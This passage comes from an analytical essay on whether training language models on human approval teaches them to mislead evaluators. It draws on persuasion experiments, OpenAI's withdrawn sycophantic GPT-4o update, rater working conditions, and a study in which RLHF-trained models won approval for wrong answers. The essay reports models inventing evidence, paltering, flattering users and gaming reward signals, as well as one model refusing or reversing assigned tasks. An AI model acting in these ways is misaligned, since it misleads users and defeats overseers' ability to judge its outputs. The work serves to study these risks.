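The change in instructions also made the model much more accurate without making it less informative. Across both kinds of conversation, GPT-4o averaged 12.6 substantive claims per conversation before the change and 12.0 after it. It must have been able to distinguish doubtful claims from sound ones to some degree, since it could leave out most of the doubtful ones when instructed to. A few sentences of instructions can therefore prevent most errors of this kind, which counts against step 4. But instructions can't supply an answer that the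 model doesn't have, so this result is little help in judging what happens with problems that are too hard for it.

The test is also easier than it looks. In the third experiment, the permission to invent evidence was withdrawn at the same time as the truth constraint was added, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. In the *Science* study, models given the ordinary information strategy were asked for facts and evidence, and they still made many false claims. A truth constraint might achieve less there, because there would be less deliberate invention to remove.

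Costello and colleagues also recruited the participants for each experiment separately, so they didn't randomly assign people to the different instructions. The average participant in the third experiment was 48, about 11 years younger than in the first two. A difference between the groups probably doesn't explain the result, because it would have had to affect promotion while leaving debunking almost unchanged. The researchers label the third experiment exploratory because they didn't register it separately, although it repeated the registered design of the second.

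The constraint made GPT-4o's arguments for the theory less effective, and in 14.8 percent of the conversations GPT-4o did not argue for the theory as instructed. In these conversations, it often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. Belief must therefore have risen by about 7.8 points in the remaining conversations to produce the overall average increase of 4.55 points. This means that of the 7.35 points lost between the second and third experiments, roughly 4 came from less effective arguments and 3 from the conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory. The paper's discussion attributes the drop largely to those conversations, but by this estimate they account for a little less than half of it.

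The accuracy constraint made the model less persuasive, but mainly when its conclusion was false. If changes in belief were a proxy for approval, the constraint would have lowered *b* and left *a* nearly the same, which is what a developer would want.

### True claims for a false conclusion

Even under the constraint, the model increased belief in theories that were nearly all false, using claims that were mostly true. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, an argument that the moon landing was a hoax can include the true claim that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the moon.

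The model relied less on falsehoods to persuade than the large effect of the constraint suggests. In the second experiment, among conversations in which the model promoted a theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, compared with 11.9 on average. In the first experiment, the figures were 10.7 and 13.6. Theories with more true facts in their favor may be overrepresented in the accurate quarter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. But it is consistent with the test in the *Science* study in which permission to fabricate did not make a model more persuasive.

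Paltering is a problem for anyone who trains models to be accurate by checking their claims one at a time. If a developer rewards a model for approval and deducts points for each false claim, the model can avoid the deductions by learning to palter, and evaluators may keep approving its wrong conclusions. Claim accuracy would rise while the false-approval rate for whole answers stayed the same. To prevent this, someone would have to judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and whether the model has left out anything important, which is much harder than looking up a fact.

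### Different models with the same instructions

Instructions can't explain every loss of accuracy. In the *Science* study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was much less accurate than the August 2024 version under the same instructions, so something in OpenAI's training must have caused the drop.

The fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues shows how much developers' choices can matter. They randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four leading models with its default safeguards, and the instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence.

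| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory as instructed | Change in belief when told to promote (points) | False claims when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and openly refused in another 15.6 percent. The other three models mostly did as instructed and made far more false claims than GPT-4o had with the same permission. Part of the difference between them and GPT-5.2 arises because the measure counts assertions of the theory as well as the evidence for it, so a model that argues for a false theory makes some false claims by definition. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most persuasive of these three, with about half the share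 of false claims of the other two, so this experiment also gives no evidence that inventing more makes a model more convincing.

FAR.AI also tracks whether models will argue for extreme positions at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that newer GPT and Claude models had become less likely to do so, while newer Gemini models had become more likely. But Claude Opus 4.6 still promoted conspiracy theories in the study by Costello and colleagues, so a model that avoids harmful persuasion in one test may not avoid it in another.

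A model that lies with permission is different from one that makes mistakes while trying to inform, and the comparison of AI with expert humans is more relevant to mistakes. In that comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues gave six models (Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the same information strategy, but the models' accuracy still "varied widely". Most of the variation must therefore come from the models themselves. They differ in size and knowledge as well as in post-training, so the comparison can't identify which of these made some of them more accurate.

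A persuasive model can also be accurate nearly all the time. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. The AI made 12,681 checkable claims in 1,448 conversations, and 95.7 percent scored above 50, the same cutoff as in the *Science* study. Even on the issue with the lowest accuracy, 83.5 percent did. More than half of the claims that missed the cutoff scored exactly 50, so the true error rate may be lower.

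That comes to almost nine claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 in the average conversation of the *Science* study, where only 81 percent of all claims were accurate. The issues and the models differed, so the comparison is loose. But a model can evidently make more claims than the *Science* average with far fewer errors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that giving people a lot of information makes mistakes unavoidable. The most persuasive conversations contained 22 or more claims, which could still be too many for a model to get right.

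The objection is therefore mostly correct about the persuasion experiments. A persuasive model's accuracy depends heavily on its instructions and on how its developer trained it, so step 3 describes what happened under particular conditions, not a general law.

### Ratings that favored the misleading model

But developers also train models on approval, and it isn't obvious that approval favors accuracy any more than persuasion does. Costello and colleagues asked participants to rate the model right after the conversation, which is also how a developer could collect feedback. In the first experiment, people who had talked with the model that promoted their conspiracy theory rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 among those who had talked with the debunking model. Participants also rated the promoting model higher for giving them new information (6.15 against 5.14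 out of 10) and for being collaborative. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more among the people the promoting model had misled. Participants rated the two models about equally unbiased. The pattern was similar in the second experiment, which used standard GPT-4o.

The difference in argument strength is about a third of a standard deviation. If both sets of ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of the misleading model would be higher than one of the debunking model about 59 percent of the time. A reward model trained on such comparisons would learn a small but consistent preference for the misleading conversations, which many rounds of training can amplify.

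These ratings don't prove that people like false claims. Participants chose theories they half believed, so the debunking model had to contradict them while the promoting model supported what they already suspected. They may have preferred the promoting model because it agreed with them. In that case, a reward model would learn to favor agreement, and the effect on accuracy would depend on how often users are right.

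In the same paper, however, Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, leaving out conversations in which the model didn't argue for its assigned side, and found that a combined rating favored debunking by 0.23 standard deviations. For this to be consistent with the first two experiments, ratings in the last two would have to favor debunking by a wide margin. The paper's discussion doesn't reconcile the results and repeats that people rated the misleading model more favorably. It is safest to treat that higher rating as a finding about GPT-4o without a truth constraint.

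Wrong answers to ordinary factual questions can also be convincing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested AI assistants that argued for assigned answers to questions participants had already answered on their own. Participants accepted false answers 82 percent of the time, at least as often as true ones. The study measured acceptance, not ratings, but people who accept a wrong answer seem unlikely to rate it as wrong.

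After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants talked with a second copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims. In the second experiment, this lowered their belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. One participant was initially 49 percent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. Her confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10 percent after the correction. A developer who asked for ratings would probably get very different feedback before the correction than after it.

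Participants were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the share who would post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2. Promotion raised the share who would post in favor by at most 8.8 points, and the increase was not statistically significant for any of the models. Costello and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to share something that might be false because it could hurt their reputation, a risk they don't face when clicking a thumbs-up button in a private chat.

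### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of how this happened, reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

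The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favor agreeable answers. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

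OpenAI then gave the new version of the model to a small group of users and compared it with the old one, and the results suggested that they liked it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

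The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. This fits the conspiracy experiments, in which people liked the misleading model before they learned what was wrong with its claims. The remedies in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* included changes to training and to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation.

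This is good evidence that training on approval can push a widely used model toward pleasing people, but weaker evidence for step 6. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings. Its account also doesn't include the model's error rates before and after the update, so we can't tell whether the false-approval rate rose. The company noticed the problem within days, partly because the flattery was conspicuous. It might have taken much longer to notice a model that made subtle errors sound convincing.

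The account may also help explain the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released before the withdrawn update. OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, which focused on personality and helpfulness and each involved new post-training. If the March version came from one of these updates, its greater persuasiveness and lower accuracy could be side effects of training the model to be more pleasant and helpful. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't discuss either property.

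### Rewarding opinion change, approval or correctness

The objection is that models lose accuracy because they are trained and told to persuade, without regard for truth. One reply is that training models on approval does much the same, so the objection explains the cause but doesn't show that developers avoid it. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how similar the two kinds of training are.

A model trained to change opinions has an assigned side and gains little by telling people what they already think. Suppose a user is 95 percent sure of something false. Agreeing with her can raise her confidence by at most 5 points, so a reward model that predicts opinion change would give that reply a low score. A reward model that predicts ratings might give it the highest score. Training on opinion change therefore encourages a model to overwhelm people with arguments, while training on ratings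 encourages it to agree with them. The political experiments told the model which side to take, so they are a poor guide to how models come to agree with users' false beliefs.

The two kinds of training are more alike when a user has no firm opinion. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed and shortened the AI's replies, both persuasion and ratings fell. They also found that people felt as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to favor long, informative replies and would have little basis for penalizing false claims in them.

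Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily with the data from the *Science* study. They could train one reward model only on opinion change and another only on participants' ratings, have each select from the same drafts, and fact-check the selected replies. If the ratings model's selections were just as inaccurate, the answer to the objection would be much stronger. If they were more accurate, participants' ratings would have to contain some information about truth that their changes of opinion don't.

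Developers don't train on ratings alone, either. OpenAI lists several questions that its reward signals address, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The effect of such a mixture depends on the weights. In a simplified version with only two signals, the reward is

R = w·c + (1 − w)·u

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, *u* is its expected approval from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight on correctness. A wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct one if its approval is higher by more than w/(1 − w). At *w* = 0.2 this threshold is 0.25, so a flattering wrong answer with 70 percent approval beats an unwelcome correct one with 40 percent. At *w* = 0.3 the threshold is about 0.43, and the correct answer wins. At 0.5 or above, a wrong answer can never win. A developer can therefore tolerate a good deal of bias in its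 users' ratings if it puts enough weight on correctness. Adding a new approval signal without adjusting the others lowers *w*, which resembles what OpenAI thinks happened to its primary signal in April 2025, although it doesn't say what that signal measured.

The formula assumes that somebody knows *c*. When software can't check the answer, as with a legal argument or medical advice, the developer has to ask a person or another model whether it is correct, and that judgment is also a form of approval. Raising *w* then only shifts weight from users' approval to the evaluator's. This may still help a lot if the evaluator is an expert with time to check the answer, but it doesn't remove the incentive to look right.

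How well the objection holds in practice therefore depends on how much of a model's training uses answers that can be checked without such a verdict. OpenAI mentions correctness in its account but doesn't say how it measures correctness, how much weight it gives it, or on what share of training tasks it can measure it.

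## Whether results on political attitudes carry over to evaluators

Step 5 of the argument assumes that findings about people's political attitudes also apply to evaluators' verdicts. Persuasion research itself gives a reason to doubt that those findings extend to other outcomes.

### Changing minds and collecting signatures

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI that changes people's attitudes also gets them to act. Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Some participants talked with a model about a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the welfare of pigs, and the model tried to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with a model about a topic such as recycling. Conversations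 averaged 5 turns and 7 minutes.

Participants rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation. They could then sign it on a separate website, which required giving their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Participants could also direct money to the organization. In the first experiment they could donate part of a bonus of 50 pence to £4, and in the second they chose which charity would get 25 pence.

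The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also donated 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus.

The first experiment tested 15 conditions, combining five models with three kinds of persuasive conversation. Across those conditions, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signatures was only 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, it was 0.18. If persuasiveness were a single ability, the conditions that changed attitudes most should also have produced the most signatures.

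These correlations are imprecise because they come from few conditions. A standard approximation gives 95 percent intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The results for individual strategies are more informative. In the first experiment, supplying facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the random instructions. In the second experiment, supplying facts was among the best strategies for attitudes and the worst for signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a strategy that let the model choose among all the methods raised it by 23.7.

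Conditions in which participants said they had learned more also changed attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but they didn't produce more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16). Attitudes changed mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did, which likely explains the difference. Supporters had little left to be convinced of, but some may not have signed yet.

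Every strategy increased petition signing, although the best one for changing attitudes was the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing about two thirds as much as the most effective strategy. The strategies differed much more in their effects on attitudes, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some had no detectable effect. Someone who knew only the results on attitudes would have correctly predicted that AI can get people to sign petitions, but would have chosen the least effective strategy for doing so.

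Both findings matter for step 5. If only the ability to influence people carries over to evaluators, training could still teach a model to win approval for wrong outputs. But the model might not do it by making many factual claims, so the loss of accuracy in step 3 might not follow. We can't tell from the petition results whether an evaluator's verdict is more like signing a petition or reporting an attitude in a survey. Approving an output is an act, like signing, but it takes no more effort than moving a survey slider.

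### Policy, money and health

Persuasion results also differ by topic. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro try to influence 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, how to divide an investment between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two dietary supplements to choose. The funds and supplements were fictitious. A control group read cards arguing for one side and did not talk with a model.

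Compared with the cards, Gemini was most effective on investments, less so on policy and least on health. In one health condition, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views. Results in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that success in one domain poorly predicts success in another.

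Some of the difference between domains may come from the health cards, which presented reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive. This would make Gemini look weaker by comparison. Participants also rated Gemini as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its safeguards.

On policy, the researchers gave Gemini the same kind of hidden goal in two conditions. In one they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. Such tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of its replies in the first condition and 8.8 percent in the second, but the number of people it influenced did not differ significantly. Counting suspicious tactics in a model's output would therefore be a poor way to estimate its effect on evaluators.

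### How an evaluator's task differs

The table compares a typical participant in a political persuasion experiment with an evaluator, and gives the likely effect of each difference on the approval formula. In the formula, *a* is the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve, and *b* is the share of wrong outputs they approve.

| | Survey participant | Evaluator | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
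| Judgment | Her own opinion | A verdict on an output | *a* and *b* have a meaning only for verdicts |
| Right answer | None that everyone accepts | Often one she can check | Lowers *b* |
| Stake | None | Pay, sometimes for accuracy | Increases *a* − *b* if it makes her careful |
| Help | None provided | References, tests, time | Lowers *b*, may raise *a* |
| Repetition | One or a few conversations | Many verdicts over many rounds of training | Raises *b* if the model adapts faster than she does |
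| Judge | A person | A person or a model | Can change both *a* and *b* |
| Attention | Hard to get outside a paid study | Part of the job | Applies changes in *a* and *b* to every output |
| Timing | The effect has to last | The verdict counts immediately | Preserves the full change in *a* and *b* |
| Length of the output | Matters little if she doesn't check | Can exceed the time for checking | Raises *b* |

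Because of the first difference, we can't convert the persuasion effect directly into a change in *a* or *b*. A participant can find a model's arguments excellent and still oppose the policy because of her values, while an evaluator can approve a well-argued essay whose conclusion she rejects. An evaluator may also be easier to influence than a participant, since she usually has no prior opinion about, for example, whether a computer program works.

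### A quiz with right answers

The experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is closer to evaluation than studies of political attitudes are, because its questions had right answers and participants earned money for getting them right. In the first of two studies, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. The second study used DeepSeek v3 and a somewhat different set of questions. The researchers prohibited web searches and AI tools.

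If we count choosing the answer the persuader argued for as approval, we can estimate *a* and *b* from the accuracy figures. The rows without a persuader show how often people chose the same kind of answer on their own.

| Persuader | Chose the right answer when it was argued for (*a*) | Chose the wrong answer when it was argued for (*b*) | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first study | 70.2% | 29.8% | 40.4 points |
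| Human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 40.4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 37.5 points |
| None, second study | 75.3% | 24.7% | 50.6 points |
| DeepSeek v3 | 83.6% | 42.2% | 41.4 points |

Both models raised *b* more than *a*. For Claude the difference is small, and using the paper's separate measure of how often people complied with the persuader would put *a* − *b* at about 43 points instead of 37.5. For DeepSeek, *b* rose about twice as much as *a*. One reason may be that people already chose most of the right answers on their own, which left less room for *a* to rise.

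This supports step 5, because it shows that models can raise the false-approval rate even when a question has a right answer and people are paid to find it. The support is limited because quiz takers couldn't look anything up and the models were given the answer to defend. There was also no unpaid group, so we can't tell how much the payment protected people.

The models may also have persuaded people differently than in the political experiments. Liu and colleagues found that words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally", accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's 7.6-point lead over human persuaders. When they analyzed several features of the text together, the number of words no longer had a reliable effect. In the June 2026 comparison with expert humans, the number of claims explained AI's lead, but certainty didn't. Neither analysis varied the wording at random, so these features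 could reflect the effect of something else. Still, people may be swayed more by a confident tone when choosing between two factual answers and more by information when forming an opinion.

### How much checking evaluators do

An evaluator with a stake in a verdict doesn't necessarily benefit from getting it right. Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers can earn more than $50 an hour on some assignments, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarizes reporting by 404 Media. But one contractor who had trained models for several companies admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

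Careless verdicts like these reduce *a* − *b*. Suppose careful evaluators approve 80 percent of correct outputs and 40 percent of wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. If a tenth of all verdicts are coin flips, the rates become 77 and 41 percent, and the gap shrinks to 36 points. If that tenth are instead the opposite of what a careful evaluator would decide, the gap shrinks to 32 points. A smaller gap makes correct answers less rewarding, but according to Rad and colleagues' analysis, it would only slow training.

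Tools should help more than pay does, but evaluators don't always have them. The same contractors and their reviewers weren't allowed to use AI. That rule makes sense for a company that wants human judgments, but it takes away a quick way to search a long answer for errors.

Several older reports describe Google's raters working under tight limits:

- When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, some raters had as little as three minutes for a task, and guidelines told them they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.
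- In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported that raters could no longer skip questions outside their expertise. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note.
- Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the *Guardian*'s account of a Gemini rater whose time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response.

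These accounts rely mostly on leaked guidelines and anonymous workers, so they don't establish what is typical. They do show that an evaluator can have little more opportunity to check an answer than a survey participant has. A rater who understands only an answer's style and format would approve correct and wrong answers about equally often, so *a* and *b* would be nearly the same. An expert who has a day and can run tests could bring *b* close to zero.

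Evaluators who know the subject may still be persuaded if they don't have time to check the claims. In the June 2026 comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated AI's lead over human persuaders at 7.0 points among participants with relatively little knowledge of the issue and 5.4 points among those with relatively high knowledge. But they measured general knowledge of a political issue, which is a weak proxy for professional expertise.

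### Judging the same model many times

Quiz takers became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by 1.58 points with each question, or about 14 points from the first question to the tenth. Its success in arguing for right answers fell by only 0.45 points per question, which was not statistically significant. In the formula, experience lowered *b* much more than *a*.

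Some people may have learned to distrust Claude after catching it in a mistake. Quiz takers who remained at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one complied on later questions 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for other quiz takers. Those who caught Claude may have been more knowledgeable or skeptical to begin with, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the experience. There was no similar drop with human persuaders.

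An evaluator who judges thousands of outputs from the same model has far more opportunity to learn its habits than someone who has a single conversation with it. In training, however, a reward model often takes the evaluators' place, and their experience can then lower *b* only if the developer collects new verdicts and updates the reward model. Meanwhile, every round of training changes the model that writes the answers. No participant in the political experiments faced a model that had adapted to her verdicts, so results from a single conversation may understate how far *b* can rise.

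### Models as evaluators

The political experiments are an even less direct guide when the evaluator is a model, because all their participants were people. A model can read every line of a long answer without getting bored, and it may have access to a search engine, but rhetoric can still influence it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) had 14 models grade solutions to mathematics problems and found that persuasive language swayed all of them, often raising the scores they gave to wrong solutions. Persuasion can therefore raise *b* even in mathematics, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

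However, a neutral description can evidently mislead a model as much as a forceful appeal. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) studied models that evaluate answers to questions about images. It compared 41 ways of writing an explanation for an answer and had three models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each contained, such as flattery, urgency or appeals to authority. The raters largely agreed, but their ratings had almost no correlation with how far the explanations misled the evaluators. Removing all the rhetoric from a model's answers might therefore barely change the false-approval rate.

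### Why evaluators may be easier to influence

Several obstacles to political persuasion don't apply to evaluators. The first is getting people's attention. Participants in the petition experiments were paid to talk with a model, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may be hard to get people to do this outside a survey. In politics, a message that moves its readers by 10 points moves the public by only 1 point if one person in ten reads it. Evaluators, like the participants, are paid to read the output, so any change in *a* or *b* applies to nearly everything they judge. In this respect, the experiments are a better model of evaluation than of politics.

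Political persuasion also fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from their comparison of AI with expert humans, and 2,782 people rated the same political issues 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but the decline in AI's effect on attitudes is too large to be due to chance.

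Losing about 85 percent of the effect before an election would be a serious problem for a political campaign, but it makes no difference to training, because the evaluator's verdict is recorded right after she reads the output. Even if she would reject the same answer a month later, the model has already received its reward. Some ratings are not used this way. Google told Engadget that its raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. Such ratings can still influence which version of a model a company releases, but the developer has more time to revisit them before acting.

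The last obstacle is the reader's ability to check what she reads, and long answers make checking harder. In the June 2026 experiments, AI made a factual claim about every 23 seconds. Participants largely failed to notice which claims were false, and even a careful participant would have had little chance to check them all. At the same number of claims per word, a 500-word answer contains about 10 claims. A rater with 15 minutes would have at most 90 seconds to check each one, and less if she had to compare two answers.

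How much this raises *b* depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose an answer is wrong because of a single false claim, and the evaluator has time to check five claims chosen at random. If the answer contains 10 claims, she has a 50 percent chance of finding the false one. If it contains 40, her chance is 12.5 percent. But if 30 percent of the claims are false, five checks will find at least one more than 80 percent of the time at either length. Adding claims therefore hides an isolated error much better than it hides general unreliability. As models become more accurate, more of their wrong answers may contain only one error, and an evaluator with limited time is most likely to approve those.

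## What experiments on evaluators' approval show

Step 5 can rest on experiments with evaluators instead of experiments about political attitudes. Some researchers have trained models on approval and then checked how often evaluators approved wrong outputs. Others have made models more persuasive and measured how this affected the accuracy of the people and models judging them.

### Three minutes for a question, ten for a program

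The most direct experiment, though old for this field, is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each on stand-ins for human approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for training on approval through a reward model.

One model, built on Llama-2-7B, answered questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. For each question, it chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. The other, built on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark that averages 34 tests per problem. Both datasets have known answers, so the researchers could compare evaluators' verdicts with the truth.

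They used three different rewards:

- **Questions, task-specific reward.** A reward model learned from human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.
- **Questions, general reward.** A reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers.
- **Programs.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

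The reward for programs was meant to imitate evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts. Programs' actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

For the main results, human evaluators judged the models' outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the students also earned more for correct verdicts. The evaluators didn't know which version of a model had produced an output. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50 percent confident that it was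 correct.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approvals, where both versions were wrong | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more mistakes after the models' training than before it, so a few gullible people don't account for the results. The evaluators didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes for questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

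Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the evaluators' comments to see what training had changed. Before training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or relied on irrelevant evidence. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own few tests.

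The researchers also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained on approval. This fits the idea that a model can win undeserved approval without intending to deceive. If a model has merely learned to write arguments evaluators like, its internal activity may not differ between deception and error.

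### How much of the extra approval was faked

The false-approval figures in the table measure something narrower than *b* in the approval formula. To compare the model fairly before and after training, Wen and colleagues used only the questions that both versions got wrong. But *b* covers all of a model's wrong outputs, including those on questions that the other version answered correctly, which evaluators may find easier or harder to judge.

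The other two rows do describe all outputs, and together they allow a better estimate. Let *E* be the share of all verdicts that are wrong. Evaluators err by rejecting correct outputs or approving wrong ones, so

E = p·(1 − a) + (1 − p)·b

Combining this with the formula for approval, A = p·a + (1 − p)·b, gives

faked approval = (1 − p)·b = (A + E − p)/2

earned approval = p·a = (A − E + p)/2

If correctness stays constant, faked approval changes by half the sum of the changes in *A* and *E*, and earned approval changes by half the difference (the change in *A* minus the change in *E*). This calculation is not in the paper.

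| | Change in faked approval (points) | Change in earned approval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Questions, general reward | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Programs | about +14.3 | about 0 |

Almost all the additional approval was therefore faked. With the task-specific reward, evaluators also approved fewer correct answers, so faked approval grew by more than the 6.0-point rise in overall approval. These estimates aren't very sensitive to the assumption about correctness, since a one-point change in *p* would shift each by only half a point.

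One can also estimate *a* − *b* for the questions. A later replication puts the question model's accuracy at roughly 50 percent, and at exactly 50 percent the formula for *E* reduces to *a* − *b* = 1 − 2*E*. On that basis, the gap fell from 18 points to 4 with the general reward, and from 14 points to −17 with the task-specific one, which would mean that evaluators in the second case did worse than chance. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that when the gap is negative, training on the evaluators' verdicts makes wrong answers more common. The estimate is rough because it comes from 250 questions, but even if the gap were only close to zero, being right would add little to a model's reward.

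### A control with correctness as the reward

To check whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. The question-answering model was rewarded only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 items.

Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than under the other rewards. Training with the same algorithm misled people far less when the reward was accurate. When evaluators judged programs, their confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right.

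The result for questions is only partly encouraging. The reward for choosing the right answer did not encourage better explanations, and evaluators often responded to the explanations by marking themselves unsure, which counted as not approving. That protects people from wrong answers but also leads them to reject some right ones. A developer who also wanted useful explanations would have to reward them, which would usually require someone to judge them. Because the control works only where the answers are known, it is better evidence about the cause of the problem than about a remedy.

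### A reward model that never saw the passage

For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and reran part of it. They found that the reward models for question answering had scored each argument without seeing the passage it was about, so the scores could reflect whether an argument sounded right but not whether the passage supported it.

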